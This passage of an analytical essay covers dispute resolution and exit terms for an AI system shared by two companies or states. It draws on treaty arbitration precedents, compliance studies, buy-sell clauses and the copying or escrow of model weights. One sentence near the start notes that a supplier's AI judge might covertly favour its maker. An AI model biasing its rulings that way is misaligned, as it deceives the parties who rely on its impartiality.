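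Using an AI judge also creates a conflict of interest that a construction company wouldn't face. Few companies have the best models, so the judge's supplier may be A, B or one of their closest competitors. The supplier could read confidential evidence about a rival's training methods, and its model might favour its maker in ways that are hard to detect. Running a model with downloadable weights on a neutral party's computers would keep the evidence confidential, but it wouldn't remove any bias. If A and B want an AI to help with their smaller disputes, they should agree on the model and version before a dispute arises, test it on pairs of identical cases with the companies' names swapped, and have a human arbitrator read the evidence before seeing the AI's draft decision.

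## Treaty arbitration between states

Suppose A and B are governments instead of companies, and B accuses A of secretly training its own model on the shared computers. B can take A to an international court only if A has consented. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in 1923, and it still holds. A state can consent in the project's treaty, in a special agreement about one dispute, or in a general declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court. More than 70 states have made such declarations. But of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain has one in force, so a project that includes the United States or China needs a consent clause in its treaty.

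Even if B wins, A's property may be immune from seizure. A state that agrees to arbitrate usually gives up its immunity from the claim, but not its immunity from having assets seized to pay the award. National courts generally protect embassies, military equipment and central bank reserves, but are more willing to allow the seizure of property that a state uses for business. B might therefore be able to seize a data centre that A uses to sell computing time, but would not be able to seize one that A's defence ministry runs.

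A ruling against a state may be impossible to enforce. The UN Charter lets the winner of an ICJ case turn to the Security Council if the other side doesn't comply, but any permanent member can veto action there. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment Nicaragua had won against it.

### What four shared projects wrote down

Governments have built expensive technology together before, and their treaties deal with disputes in very different ways.

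| Project | Who may bring a case | To whom | Does the result bind? | If a party won't appoint an arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat (1971) | Any member state, or Intelsat itself | A tribunal of three | Yes | After 60 days, the chairman of a standing panel appoints one |
| CERN (1953) | Any member state, against another | The International Court of Justice, unless they agree on something else | Yes | It makes no difference, because the judges already sit |
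| International Space Station | The partners concerned, acting together | Whatever form they agree on | Only if they agree to that | There is no arbitration |
| ITER (2006) | Any member can demand mediation; anything further needs agreement | The chair of the project's council, as mediator | No, unless they agree to a binding procedure | There is no arbitration |

Intelsat, the satellite consortium with the weighted votes, had the most complete clause. Its definitive agreement, in the United Nations Treaty Series, sends legal disputes to arbitration if the parties can't settle them within a reasonable time. *Annex C*, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, keeps online, sets out the procedure. Member states nominate legal experts, and their assembly picks eleven as a standing panel. A state with a complaint names one arbitrator, and the other side has 60 days to name another. If it doesn't, the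 panel's chairman does. The two arbitrators then have 30 days to agree on a president from the panel. If they don't, the chairman can choose one within ten days. A hostile respondent can therefore delay the tribunal by about 100 days, plus the time the chairman takes to fill the respondent's seat.

The annex also has rules for when a state does not take part. If an arbitrator resigns and nobody fills the vacancy, the other two can finish the case. If one side presents no arguments, the tribunal can rule for the other side after checking that the claim is sound. Every member has to supply the information the tribunal needs, and the tribunal can annul a decision by Intelsat's organs. An AI project could use most of these rules unchanged.

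Under the Intelsat agreement, a case that has started continues even if a state leaves, but a dispute that arises after it leaves can be arbitrated only with its consent. The agreement does not clearly cover a dispute that arose before the state left but had not yet been filed. Since a member could leave on three months' notice, a state that expected to lose could try to leave before a case was filed. An AI treaty should close this gap by giving partners several years after a member leaves to bring claims about its conduct as a member.

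MacAskill's draft treaty has no arbitration clause, but he could adapt one from Intelsat's text. Forethought's historical study of Intelsat lists enforcement among the details for future work.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) sends disputes to an existing tribunal instead of requiring its members to form one. The clause covers only disputes between member states, so a country with a complaint against the laboratory itself would have to take it elsewhere.

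The space station's partners promised much less. Under JAXA's *Article 23 Consultations*, they consult, first through their space agencies and then between governments, and "may" submit any unresolved dispute to a procedure they agree on. For ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, the text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006) requires a mediation meeting to start within 30 days of a request and finish within another 60, after which the mediator recommends a solution. The parties "may agree" on further steps after that. They can't sue the ITER Organization in French courts because it is immune from them, according to its *Settlement of disputes*.

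The two weak clauses belong to the International Space Station and ITER, the projects with the most rivalry among their members. The United States and Russia are partners in both, and ITER also includes China and India. CERN began among Western European states and Yugoslavia, and the United States and its allies dominated early Intelsat. Four treaties are too few to prove anything, but rivals are plausibly less willing to accept a judge. Both the station and ITER survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, probably because the partners needed each other's parts. The station, for example, relied on Russian engines to hold its orbit and on American solar panels for much of its power. AI partners lose this mutual dependence once each has a copy of the weights.

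Several of these treaties make exceptions for security. A CERN member may withhold any information if it believes that sharing it would be against its security interests. Intelsat's agreement doesn't apply to separate satellites that a member uses solely for national security, and ITER's doesn't require members to transfer technology against their export control laws. Such exceptions did little harm to particle physics, but the same AI model can write software for a ministry of health and find flaws in another country's power grid, so a state could claim the exception for almost everything. A treaty could limit this by letting the tribunal decide whether a state had plausible security grounds, with inspectors examining the secret material on the tribunal's behalf.

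### Eurodif: money within reach

Several countries founded the company Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium at a plant in France. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* reports that in 1974 the shah lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission to help build the plant, in return for the right to buy 10% of its output. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. It held its shares through Sofidif, a joint company with France. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a 1977 report that Sofidif owned 25% of Eurodif and Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, which makes Iran's indirect stake 10%. Only France had access to the enrichment technology.

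After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government abandoned the nuclear programme and stopped paying. Eurodif and Sofidif began arbitration and asked a Paris court to freeze up to nine billion francs that France owed Iran on the loan. Iran claimed immunity. An appeal court lifted the freeze in 1982, but the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that decision in 1984, and a court in Versailles kept the freeze in place in 1986. The Court of Cassation rejected Iran's last appeals in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989). Immunity did not protect the money because Iran had lent it for a commercial project and the companies' claims arose from the same project.

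This was a success for the companies, although it took ten years and covered only the freeze. The governments settled the rest by negotiation. France repaid $330 million, and in May 1987 Iran's parliament approved international arbitration over the loan, as MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987) reported. The final settlement, at the end of 1991, brought Iran's total reimbursement to $1.6 billion. American consumer prices had more than doubled since 1974, so in real terms Iran got back less than it had lent.

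By then Iran wanted the uranium after all. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver any, although Iran was still an indirect shareholder. Iran has since cited the refusal as proof that it needs its own enrichment plants.

The companies could freeze assets because the debtor had left money in their country for a clearly commercial purpose. Partners in an AI project could deliberately create the same conditions if each deposited a large sum with a bank in a third country and waived immunity for that account in writing. But a deposit can only compensate the injured state. Iran had shares and a contract and eventually recovered most of its money, but it never received any fuel, because the plant was in France. A state whose share of an AI system is a right to use a model on its rival's computers is in much the same position.

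### The Indus: two tracks and one boycott

India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty, brokered by the World Bank, in 1960. It gives Pakistan most of the water in three western rivers and lets India build certain hydroelectric plants upstream. Technical questions about a plant go to a neutral expert, an engineer, if they are on the treaty's list, while disputes about what the treaty means go to a court of arbitration. A and B would want this division of labour, and it worked for a time between India and Pakistan. Both countries accepted a neutral expert's decision on an Indian dam in 2007, and India took part in the arbitration over its Kishenganga plant, which ended in 2013.

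In 2016, Pakistan asked for a court and India asked for an expert to settle their dispute over the same two plants, Kishenganga and the larger Ratle. Each had an argument, because a limit on reservoir size is a technical matter but also depends on how one reads the treaty. The World Bank, which had to help set up both proceedings, paused in December 2016 for fear of contradictory results, then let both go ahead in 2022. India objected that the treaty did not allow parallel proceedings and boycotted the court. The court met with five members, without the two India was entitled to appoint, and ruled in July 2023 that it had jurisdiction.

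In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India accused Pakistan of backing the attack, which Pakistan denied, and put the treaty "in abeyance". The court held in June 2025 that this did not affect its competence, and later issued awards interpreting the limits on Indian plants. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026) records that a three-day hearing on the treaty's status and on interim measures ended on 28 April 2026.

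On 31 August, the court ruled unanimously that no ground, including those India had given publicly, could justify suspending or ending the treaty, according to Geo News' *The Hague court orders India to uphold Indus Water Treaty with Pakistan* (2026). It also barred India from pouring concrete for Ratle's dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after the neutral expert's final decision, which the expert should deliver around 16 July 2027.

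The interim order is well designed because it lets India keep building the parts that don't affect the dispute but requires it to stop before the disputed design becomes permanent. Others can also check that India complies, since satellites can photograph a dam wall. A tribunal in an AI dispute could similarly let a state prepare data and test small models, but not start the large training run.

But the order works only if India obeys it. India replied that the "so-called" court was illegally constituted and had no say over its sovereign decisions, and its position was unchanged on 20 November (The New Indian Express, *MEA says Indus Waters Treaty stance unchanged*, 2026). In *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters*, Krishnan (2026) asked several analysts what difference the award would make. Ayesha Siddiqa, a Pakistani political scientist, thought that it gave Pakistan a moral edge but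 that the court could not enforce it. Shanthie Mariet D'Souza, who studies South Asia, said nothing changed materially for India.

The analysts also agreed that India can't cut off the rivers soon, because it would need dams and canals that take years or decades to build. Pakistan therefore has time to use the ruling in diplomacy, even if the ruling persuades nobody quickly. By contrast, a state that leaves an AI treaty and takes the model weights gains its advantage the same day.

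Drafters should name one person to decide, within a fortnight, whether a question is technical or legal, and make that decision final. If a question is both, the tribunal can first interpret the treaty's wording and the expert can then apply it. In this dispute, such a rule would have avoided six years of delay and removed India's best argument for ignoring the court, though it would not have stopped India from suspending the treaty in 2025.

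### The WTO: judges that one member could block

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had one of the most effective courts that states have created. A panel heard each trade dispute first, and the loser could appeal to an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each appeal. A ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, voted against it, so no country could block one alone. A state that ignored a ruling faced trade sanctions from the other side.

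However, appointing the judges required everyone's consent. American governments of both parties complained that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers and missed its deadlines. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of one judge, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. As the judges' terms expired, their number fell until only one remained on 11 December 2019, too few to hear new appeals.

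The treaty still gave the loser a right to appeal, and a panel's ruling could not take effect while an appeal was pending. Many losing states therefore stopped cases for good by appealing to a court with no judges. In December 2022, for example, panels rejected the United States' claim that its steel and aluminium tariffs fell under a national security exception. The United States appealed, saying it would not let the WTO judge its security.

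In 2020, the European Union, China, Canada and others set up a substitute for the WTO's appeals court, in which members agree in advance to send their appeals to arbitrators. It has produced rulings, and more than fifty WTO members had joined by 2025, though the United States had not. A voluntary substitute is worth having because it can keep a court going among the members that want one, but it does not bind the member whose refusal caused the problem.

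Intelsat's annex avoided this weakness. The assembly chose the panel by vote, so no single state could keep it empty, and an arbitrator whose term ended stayed on until pending cases were over. A treaty for a shared AI should go further and keep every judge in office until a successor arrives. It should also let the earlier decision stand if there is nobody to hear an appeal.

### The Iran deal: a veto turned round

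Under the nuclear deal of 2015, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. The drafters knew that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so they included a mechanism that became known as snapback. If a participant in the deal notified the Council of significant non-performance, the old sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Because the vote was on continuing the relief, a permanent member could use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them.

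The snapback mechanism proved hard to use when the United States tried to trigger it in 2020. The United States had left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, but argued that the Security Council's resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council did not restore its sanctions on Iran.

France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the Iran nuclear deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025 that would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. A resolution to continue it won only four votes on 19 September. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. Iran, Russia and China declared this void, arguing that the Europeans had broken the deal and had not properly followed its complaints procedure. They treated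 the Security Council's resolution on the deal as having expired on 18 October, its original end date. The deal's advisory board for disputes could give only non-binding opinions, and no court had jurisdiction, so states still disagree about whether the sanctions are in force, and only some apply them.

Iran's friends on the Council could not block snapback, as its drafters intended, but not everyone recognised the result. A similar clause for a shared AI might cut off a state's access to the next model 30 days after a complaint unless the other members vote to continue it. The treaty would have to define who may complain, whether a state that is itself in breach still can, and what steps must come first. It should also let a standing tribunal rule on those points within the 30 days. Otherwise the two sides will spend that time arguing about whether the clause was properly invoked instead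 of about the violation.

Automatic sanctions can be abused. If a complaint alone is enough to trigger the process, a state with allies can punish a rival on weak evidence, because the sanction takes effect unless members vote to stop it. If continuing a state's access required a two-thirds vote, a country with more than a third of the votes could cut off a rival alone. Requiring an inspector's report before a complaint can proceed would reduce this risk, but it would give the accused state a reason to obstruct inspectors unless refusing them access counted against it.

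### How often states comply

These four cases make international rulings look weaker than they are on average, because quiet compliance attracts little attention. *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (Ginsburg and McAdams, 2004) found that states had complied with about two-thirds of the ICJ's judgments. *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (Llamzon, 2007) concluded that almost all of the decisions it examined had achieved substantial though imperfect compliance. *Compliance by WTO Members with Adverse WTO Dispute Settlement Rulings* (Wilson, 2007) found that losing members almost always promised to comply and had mostly done so.

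States comply less often with interim orders. Alexianu (2023), in *Provisional, But Not (Always) Pointless*, put compliance with the ICJ's interim orders at about half. This is a problem for a shared AI because a state may need such an order to stop a training run.

These rates are hard to apply to a new kind of dispute, because states choose which disputes to take to court. Suppose there are 60 easy disputes, in which the loser would comply 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, in which it would comply 30% of the time. If states send 50 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones to court, losers comply in 45 + 3 = 48 of 60 cases, or 80%. If states sent all 100, the figure would be 66%. If an AI project's tribunal heard only hard disputes, it should expect losers to comply 30% of the time, even though the published rate would be 80%.

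Selection can also make the compliance rate understate what courts could achieve, because states often settle easy disputes without a court and those that remain may be unusually bitter. However, Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, found better compliance when both states had agreed to bring the case than when one had sued the other under an earlier general consent, as we would expect if willingness to obey explains much of the record.

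Compliance may also have little to do with the ruling. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that the treaties states keep mostly require what those states would have done anyway. Ideally, a study would compare similar disputes with and without a binding ruling. Mitchell and Hensel came closer to this in *International Institutions and Compliance with Agreements* (2007), which covers disputes over land, sea and rivers in the Americas and Western Europe. They found that states were more likely to carry out settlements that came from a binding procedure. But the states had chosen the procedure, so the finding doesn't fully separate the procedure's effect from their willingness to comply.

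The evidence, none of which involves AI disputes, supports moderate confidence in tribunals when both sides want to end the dispute, and much less when one side would gain a lot by ignoring the ruling.

### Can a ruling matter when security is at stake?

Ginsburg and McAdams think that tribunals help even when they cannot enforce their rulings. When two states would both rather avoid a fight, but each insists on its own reading of an unclear rule, a ruling gives them one reading that each can expect the other to follow. A tribunal also establishes facts that the two sides would otherwise dispute. It can make defiance riskier too, because third countries that would ignore one state's accusation may act on a neutral finding.

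Suppose that A can gain 5 by taking more than its share of computing time, but loses 20 if enough other members retaliate. Without a ruling, the members hear two conflicting accounts and the chance of retaliation is only 20%, so A expects to lose 4 and breaks the rule. If a ruling raises the chance to 60%, A expects to lose 12 and complies, even though the tribunal has no forces of its own.

The opposing view is that this works only when the stakes are modest. If secretly training a more capable model were worth 100 to A, an expected loss of 12 would not stop it, and neither would the full 20. Governments seldom let judges decide what they see as a question of survival. The United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case and ignored the judgment, and China refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration and rejected the ruling against it in 2016. Posner and Yoo argue that independent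 international courts can even harm cooperation, because states distrust judges they can't control and then avoid or defy them. They think a tribunal that the two parties appoint for a single dispute is more useful, since it has a reason to find an answer both can accept.

States do sometimes comply with rulings against them on security matters. Libya and Chad fought over the Aouzou Strip, a piece of desert on their border, before taking the dispute to the ICJ. The court awarded all of it to Chad in 1994, and Libyan troops left within months under UN observation. By then Libya had lost the war, and the territory was worth less to it than good relations with its neighbours. The case suggests that a tribunal can help a government end a contest it no longer expects to win, but it is weak evidence of how a government would act early in a contest it expects to win.

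### If A and B are states

A shared AI would produce both kinds of dispute. Most would be about money, computing time, access for engineers or the wording of the specification. The stakes in these disputes resemble those in trade, and the partners expect to keep working together, so arbitration on Intelsat's model would probably work well. Smaller members would gain most, because they have few other ways to restrain a large one.

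A dispute over a decisive lead is different, partly because a state that gains the lead has less to fear from punishment. Suppose the other members threaten to cut off A's supply of chips. The threat is serious while A depends on them, but if A's secret model soon lets it design better chips, or do much more with those it has, the same sanction harms it far less. The ruling also arrives late. An arbitration court took 16 months to rule on India's suspension of the Indus treaty, even though India wasn't there to slow the case. At the rate METR has measured, the length of software task that AI can complete grows about 22-fold in that time.

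Fact-finding remains useful even here, provided that it is fast. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is cheating. If B stays in the project while A cheats, B loses 50. If B leaves when A is honest, B throws away benefits worth 10. B should leave if it puts the chance of cheating above one in six, so at 30% it leaves, and both states start racing, quite possibly for no reason. Now suppose that inspectors who catch 80% of cheats, and never accuse an honest state, visit A and find nothing. The chance of cheating falls to

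(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.76,

or about 8%, and B stays. Nobody has enforced anything. The inspectors have only prevented a false suspicion from ending the agreement.

If A really meant to cheat, the same visit would restrain it only by making B more likely to find out early. The treaty's most important checks therefore have to come before the act. Inspectors could certify each large training run before it starts, and the computers' permits would lapse if the inspectors couldn't certify it. The members could vote to overrule the inspectors, but the run would not begin if they deadlocked or didn't vote. If A complained that the inspectors were biased, a standing tribunal could hear the complaint in two weeks while the run stayed on hold.

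No clause would stop A from seizing the computers on its own territory and starting the run. But A would have to do so openly, and B would know within a day instead of learning from a ruling more than a year later. How useful that warning is depends on what B can do in response, such as withdrawing its engineers, stopping its share of the computers or training the next model from its own copy.

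## Exit, buyout and copies of the model

A departing partner can carry on alone if it takes the weights, but has to start again if it receives only money. Co-owners should therefore agree on exit terms before any of them wants to leave. They can part in five main ways.

- One partner buys the other's share. This keeps the system whole, but the partners need a way to set the price.
- Both sell to a third party. Outsiders find it hard to value a system that they can't fully inspect. If a partner also has the right to match any bid, outsiders will be warier still, because they will win only when the party that knows the system best thinks the price is too high.
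- They divide the assets. Each can take some of the computers, data and staff. Half a set of weights is of little use, but each can take a copy.
- One keeps the system and the other keeps a licence, as Microsoft does with its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. The agreement should settle whether the licence covers later versions and who runs the model.
- They delete the model, perhaps because neither can accept the other having it.

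Buyouts are common in ordinary business. *Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Buy-Sell Clauses* (De Frutos and Kittsteiner, 2006) cites a sample of 193 American joint ventures, each with two parent companies. Between 1985 and 2000, 32% ended in a buyout and 20% in liquidation or a sale to an outsider.

### Naming the price

Under a buy-sell clause, one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. The partner naming the price has a reason not to set it too low, because it may have to sell at that price. But this protection depends on what the partners know and what they can afford.

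Suppose A values the whole system at 100, B values it at 60, and each owns half. If A names the price for a half share and knows B's value, A will offer slightly more than 30. B would rather sell at that price than buy A's half, which is worth only 30 to B, so A buys. If B names the price and knows A's value, B will set it slightly below 50, and A will again buy.

| Who names the price | Price of a half share | A ends with | B ends with |
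|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B, when A can raise only 20 | 21 | 21 | 39 |

A becomes the owner in the first two cases, but changing who names the price moves 20 from one partner to the other. In the last case A can't afford to buy, so B takes the system for 21 although A values it more, and 40 of value is lost. A would hardly do better by naming the price itself, because it could not safely name more than the 20 it can pay, and B would buy at 20.

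American courts have disagreed about such low offers. In *Shoot-Out Clauses in Partnerships and Close Corporations* (2012), Fleischer and Schneider describe a Texas case in which the court undid a sale because the buyer had knowingly exploited its partner's lack of cash and had misled it about the business. A Minnesota court found nothing wrong with a low offer that followed the contract. Drafters can give the poorer partner 30 to 60 days to raise money, let it pay in instalments, or allow it to bring in another buyer. B would have no reason to name a price of 21 if A could borrow enough to buy at that price.

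A legal bar on buying has the same effect as a lack of cash. Many countries restrict foreign ownership, so a company might be able to afford its partner's half of a data centre business but not be allowed to buy it. States may also be unable to sell. If government A cannot let B own the system at any price, B can name 99 for its half, and A will have to pay almost everything the system is worth to it. Buy-sell clauses therefore suit sponsors of similar wealth that are each free to buy or sell. States will usually do better with copies, licences or a planned end to the project.

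Naming the price is less attractive when the proposer doesn't know what the system is worth to its partner. Suppose A values the system at 100 and thinks B's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A's best price for a half share is 37.5, and B will sell at that price unless it values the whole system above 75, in which case it will buy. If B values the system at 80, it buys A's half even though the system is worth more to A.

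De Frutos and Kittsteiner show that in this situation each partner would rather choose whether to buy or sell than propose the price. They suggest that the partners bid for the right to choose. The loser names the price and receives the winning bid. In their main model, where each partner knows only its own value, the system then goes to the partner that values it more. Agreements often don't specify who must name the price, and two partners in Ontario ended up in court over this. Comcast and Telewest, equal owners of a London cable franchise, settled the question by negotiation in 1998, with Comcast's side having to name a price by a fixed date. It named about £428 million, and Telewest bought.

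The clause is also harder to use with more than two owners. Fleischer and Schneider think it can still work if the owners fall into two groups with common interests. For larger groups of owners, *The Multi-BMBY Mechanism* (2023) proposes an alternative based on simultaneous bids.

### How an expected exit changes behaviour

Exit prices affect how much the partners invest before they split. Suppose B can spend 4 on an improvement that adds 6 to the system's value for either partner, and both expect a buyout soon. B's half rises from 30 to 33 if A names the price, and the price rises from 50 to 53 if B names it. Either way, B would get back only 3 of the 4 it spent, so it doesn't invest.

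Now suppose A can make an improvement that helps only A's business. If A names the price, it keeps the full 6, because the price depends on B's value. If B names the price, A keeps only 3, so it won't spend 4 on the improvement.

A also has a reason to make the system less useful to B. If A moves important functions into its own private software and B's value falls from 60 to 40, the price A has to name falls from 30 to 20. The system is still worth as much to A, so A is 10 better off. B can protect itself by insisting on complete documentation and by testing at least once a year whether its own engineers can run the system.

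The operator can do just as much damage by choosing when to buy out its partner. In a New York case that Fleischer and Schneider recount, the managing half-owner of a company that held one building bought out its partner. Two weeks later, it had the company sell the building for 250% more than it had paid for the partner's interest. The court held that the managing owner had breached its duty to the partner. An AI operator could buy out its partner just before revealing that a new training method works. The agreement should require the operator to disclose unreleased results before any buyout, and to share the gains with its former partner if it resells or releases the system at a much higher value within, say, a year.

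A partner can also avoid the clause by taking over the other partner. Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?*, describe how Carlsberg wanted full control of a Russian brewing venture that it shared with Scottish & Newcastle. Carlsberg joined Heineken in a bid for all of Scottish & Newcastle instead of using the clause, which would have required a fair price. Scottish & Newcastle went to arbitration, but accepted the takeover in April 2008. Partners in an AI system should therefore treat a change in either sponsor's ownership as an exit, with the same price rules.

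Making exit difficult has some advantages. *The Texas Shootout under Uncertainty* (2022) finds that even a partner with a reason to end the venture would prefer the other to start the buyout procedure, which deters premature break-ups. Fleischer and Schneider cite a model in which partners commit more firmly if they have no exit clause. But they also cite one in which partners who expect to separate invest less, which makes separation more likely. A ban on voluntary exits for the first two years would protect the early investment without locking partners in permanently.

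### When partners can part efficiently

Economists call a break-up efficient if the partner that values the asset most always gets it. In 1983, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that a buyer and a sole owner can't guarantee this when neither knows what the asset is worth to the other and either might value it more, unless someone else subsidises the deal or forces them to take part. The owner gains by exaggerating what the asset is worth to it, and the buyer gains by understating this. The payments needed to make both honest add up to more than the trade is worth.

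Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, proved that shared ownership can make an efficient buyout possible, meaning that the partner who values the asset most ends up with it. Their model assumes that the partners' private values are independent draws from the same distribution and that everyone has enough cash. The procedure must make honesty each partner's best strategy if the others are honest, leave no partner expecting to do worse than by keeping its share, and balance the payments between partners. An efficient procedure that meets these conditions exists exactly when the expected gains are large enough to persuade every partner to take part and be honest, including a partner whose value leaves it the least to gain.

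The condition is easy to derive for two partners whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

1. A partner with value *v* should win with probability *v*, the chance that the other's value is lower. For honesty to be its best strategy, its expected payoff must rise at that same rate as *v* rises. The payoff is therefore *c* + *v*²/2, where *c* is a fixed amount.
2. If the partner refuses to take part, it keeps its share *r*, which is worth *rv* to it. Taking part is least attractive when *v* equals *r*, and the partner agrees even then only if *c* is at least *r*²/2.
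3. On average *v*²/2 is 1/6, so the two partners together must expect at least *r*₁²/2 + *r*₂²/2 + 1/3.
4. The asset is worth 2/3 on average to whichever partner values it more. The partners can't share out more than that, so they can part efficiently only if

*r*₁² + *r*₂² ≤ 2/3.

This condition is also sufficient, by the theorem. Equal shares give 0.5, which easily meets it. The larger owner's share can be as high as about 79%. Sole ownership gives 1, which does not meet the condition, and this is Myerson and Satterthwaite's result.

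Near-equal shares help because a partner doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling. Overstating its valuation would bring it more money as a seller but cost it more as a buyer, so it needs little extra payment to be honest. Cramton and colleagues also designed an auction that works whenever any efficient procedure does. Each partner pays its own bid minus the average of the others' bids, and larger shareholders receive compensation beforehand. A simpler auction, in which only the winner pays, always works for equal shares. With two partners and the values used above, it works only if neither holds more than 57.7%.

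*(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (2016) proves that some procedure can secure at least 63% of the best possible value, however unequal the partners' shares. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) shows that efficient trade sometimes needs no subsidy if the parties commit before they learn what the asset is worth to them.

Several of these assumptions fit AI badly. A may learn from its logs what the model is worth to B as well as to A. Moldovanu, in *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, finds that unequal information then becomes a major obstacle, whereas the main obstacle in the original model is unequal shares. The theorem also assumes that the partnership is already breaking up. If a partner has to call for the break-up while the venture still has value, the other partner can infer something about what that partner knows. *Speculative partnership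 dissolution with auctions* finds that standard auctions then fail even for two equal partners, although a suitable minimum price can solve the problem. Equal shares are a good start, but A and B also need equal access to the records.

### Buy-sell clauses in the laboratory

Business lawyers recommend buy-sell clauses so often that omitting one may count as malpractice, yet partners seldom use them. Brooks and colleagues cite a survey of 33 members of an American real estate association. All had buy-sell clauses in their agreements, and 82% said they rarely or never used them.

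Brooks and colleagues tested one explanation with 116 students in 12 sessions. In each of 16 paid rounds, pairs bargained over a firm they owned equally. The firm was worth 150 with 75% probability and 400 otherwise, and a single owner would add 100 to its value. One partner could make a single offer to buy, to sell, or to let the other choose whether to buy or sell at a stated price. If the other rejected an offer to buy or to sell, they remained joint owners and did not gain the extra 100.

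When both partners knew that the firm was worth 150, a price of 125 under the buy-sell option would split the extra 100 evenly. In theory, a proposer could take almost all of it with a simple offer of slightly more than 75 for the other's half. Proposers made simple offers in more than 90% of cases when both partners knew the value, in 84% when only the other partner knew it, and in 62% to 72% when only the proposer did. Talks failed in 15% of cases when both knew the value, but in 51% when the value was high and an uninformed partner made the offer.

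Under a shotgun clause, one partner names a price and the other must either buy or sell at it. Even a compulsory clause can still leave the partners deadlocked if neither has to name the price. Landeo and Spier tested two sets of rules with 36 students in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (2013). When the partner that knew the firm's value had to name the price, 28% of pairs divided the value equally. When either partner could volunteer, neither did in 24% of cases, and only 10% of the pairs that did separate divided the value equally. An uninformed partner that names an average price loses out because the informed partner buys when the firm is worth more and sells when it is worth less.

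This is an argument for making the operator of an AI system name the price, and it is strongest when the partners disagree about how good the model is. But if A knows exactly how little the system is worth to B's hospitals, A can exploit that by naming a price of 30, as in the example above.

Later experiments compared the buy-sell clause with an auction. In *Dissolving an ambiguous partnership*, Oechssler and Roomets (2023) gave 220 people half-shares in an asset that paid €20 or nothing, depending on the colour of a marble drawn from a bag whose contents they didn't know. The partner who valued the asset more got it in 64% of cases with an auction, 61% with a buy-sell clause and 45% with free bargaining. Bargaining did worse mainly because 32% of pairs reached no deal in five minutes and lost the asset. In similar experiments with known odds, about 90% or more of pairs reached agreement.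 In *Partnership dissolution mechanisms in the laboratory*, Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal (2012) found that the clause did slightly better than an auction, because many people simply named what the asset was worth to them.

The choice between an auction and a buy-sell clause therefore seems less important than having a compulsory procedure. Owners of a new AI model are more like the people with the bag of marbles than like the owners of an office building, since nobody can give reliable odds on what the model will earn. But the participants were mostly students playing for small sums, and none of them could copy the asset.

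### A copy for each side

When partners who co-own an AI system separate, each can keep a copy of the weights. If A's use of the system for software is worth 100 and B's use of it for hospitals is worth 60, keeping two copies might preserve the full 160, while a buyout by A would preserve only 100. Copies are therefore the better exit commercially unless competition between A and B would destroy more than 60 of that value. If they sold to the same customers and their copies ended up worth 55 and 25, the buyout would be worth 20 more.

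As a compromise, a third party can hold a sealed copy of the model in escrow and release it only after an event named in the agreement, such as the operator's bankruptcy or its refusal to serve its partner.

| Exit term | Investment before the exit | Rivalry afterwards | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy for each | Encouraged if each can use what it added; otherwise partners may hold back their best work | Two competitors start with the same model | Two sets of weights to guard, and neither partner can stop the other's |
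| Buyout with deletion | The seller invests only if the price will reflect it | One supplier, if the seller keeps nothing | One set to guard, plus any hidden copy |
| Weights in escrow | Encouraged if the partner without a copy trusts the release | No second supplier unless the event occurs | An extra store to guard, but no second working model |

Giving each partner a copy of the model roughly doubles some of the risks. If each site has an independent 5% chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft across two sites is 9.75%. Either former partner could also remove the model's safeguards or publish its weights. But a buyout leaves one party in sole control of a powerful system, which may worry everyone else more than theft does. The right choice depends on what the model can do. The partners can usually just take copies of a model that drafts invoices, but they should be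 much more reluctant to copy one that could help someone attack a power grid.

Escrow protects a dependent partner only if the escrow agent would release a usable copy. In the earlier investment example, B needed an outside option worth at least 2 to recover its cost of 4, and its own copy would give it one worth 4. B therefore has to be at least 50% confident that it would get a usable copy if the talks failed. The agent should hold the weights and the code and instructions needed to run them, replace all of these after every major new version, and occasionally rebuild the system from them to prove that it can. A threshold key can prevent the agent from opening the copy alone. The agent should also be outside the operator's country, or the government there could block the release.

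### Can anyone verify deletion?

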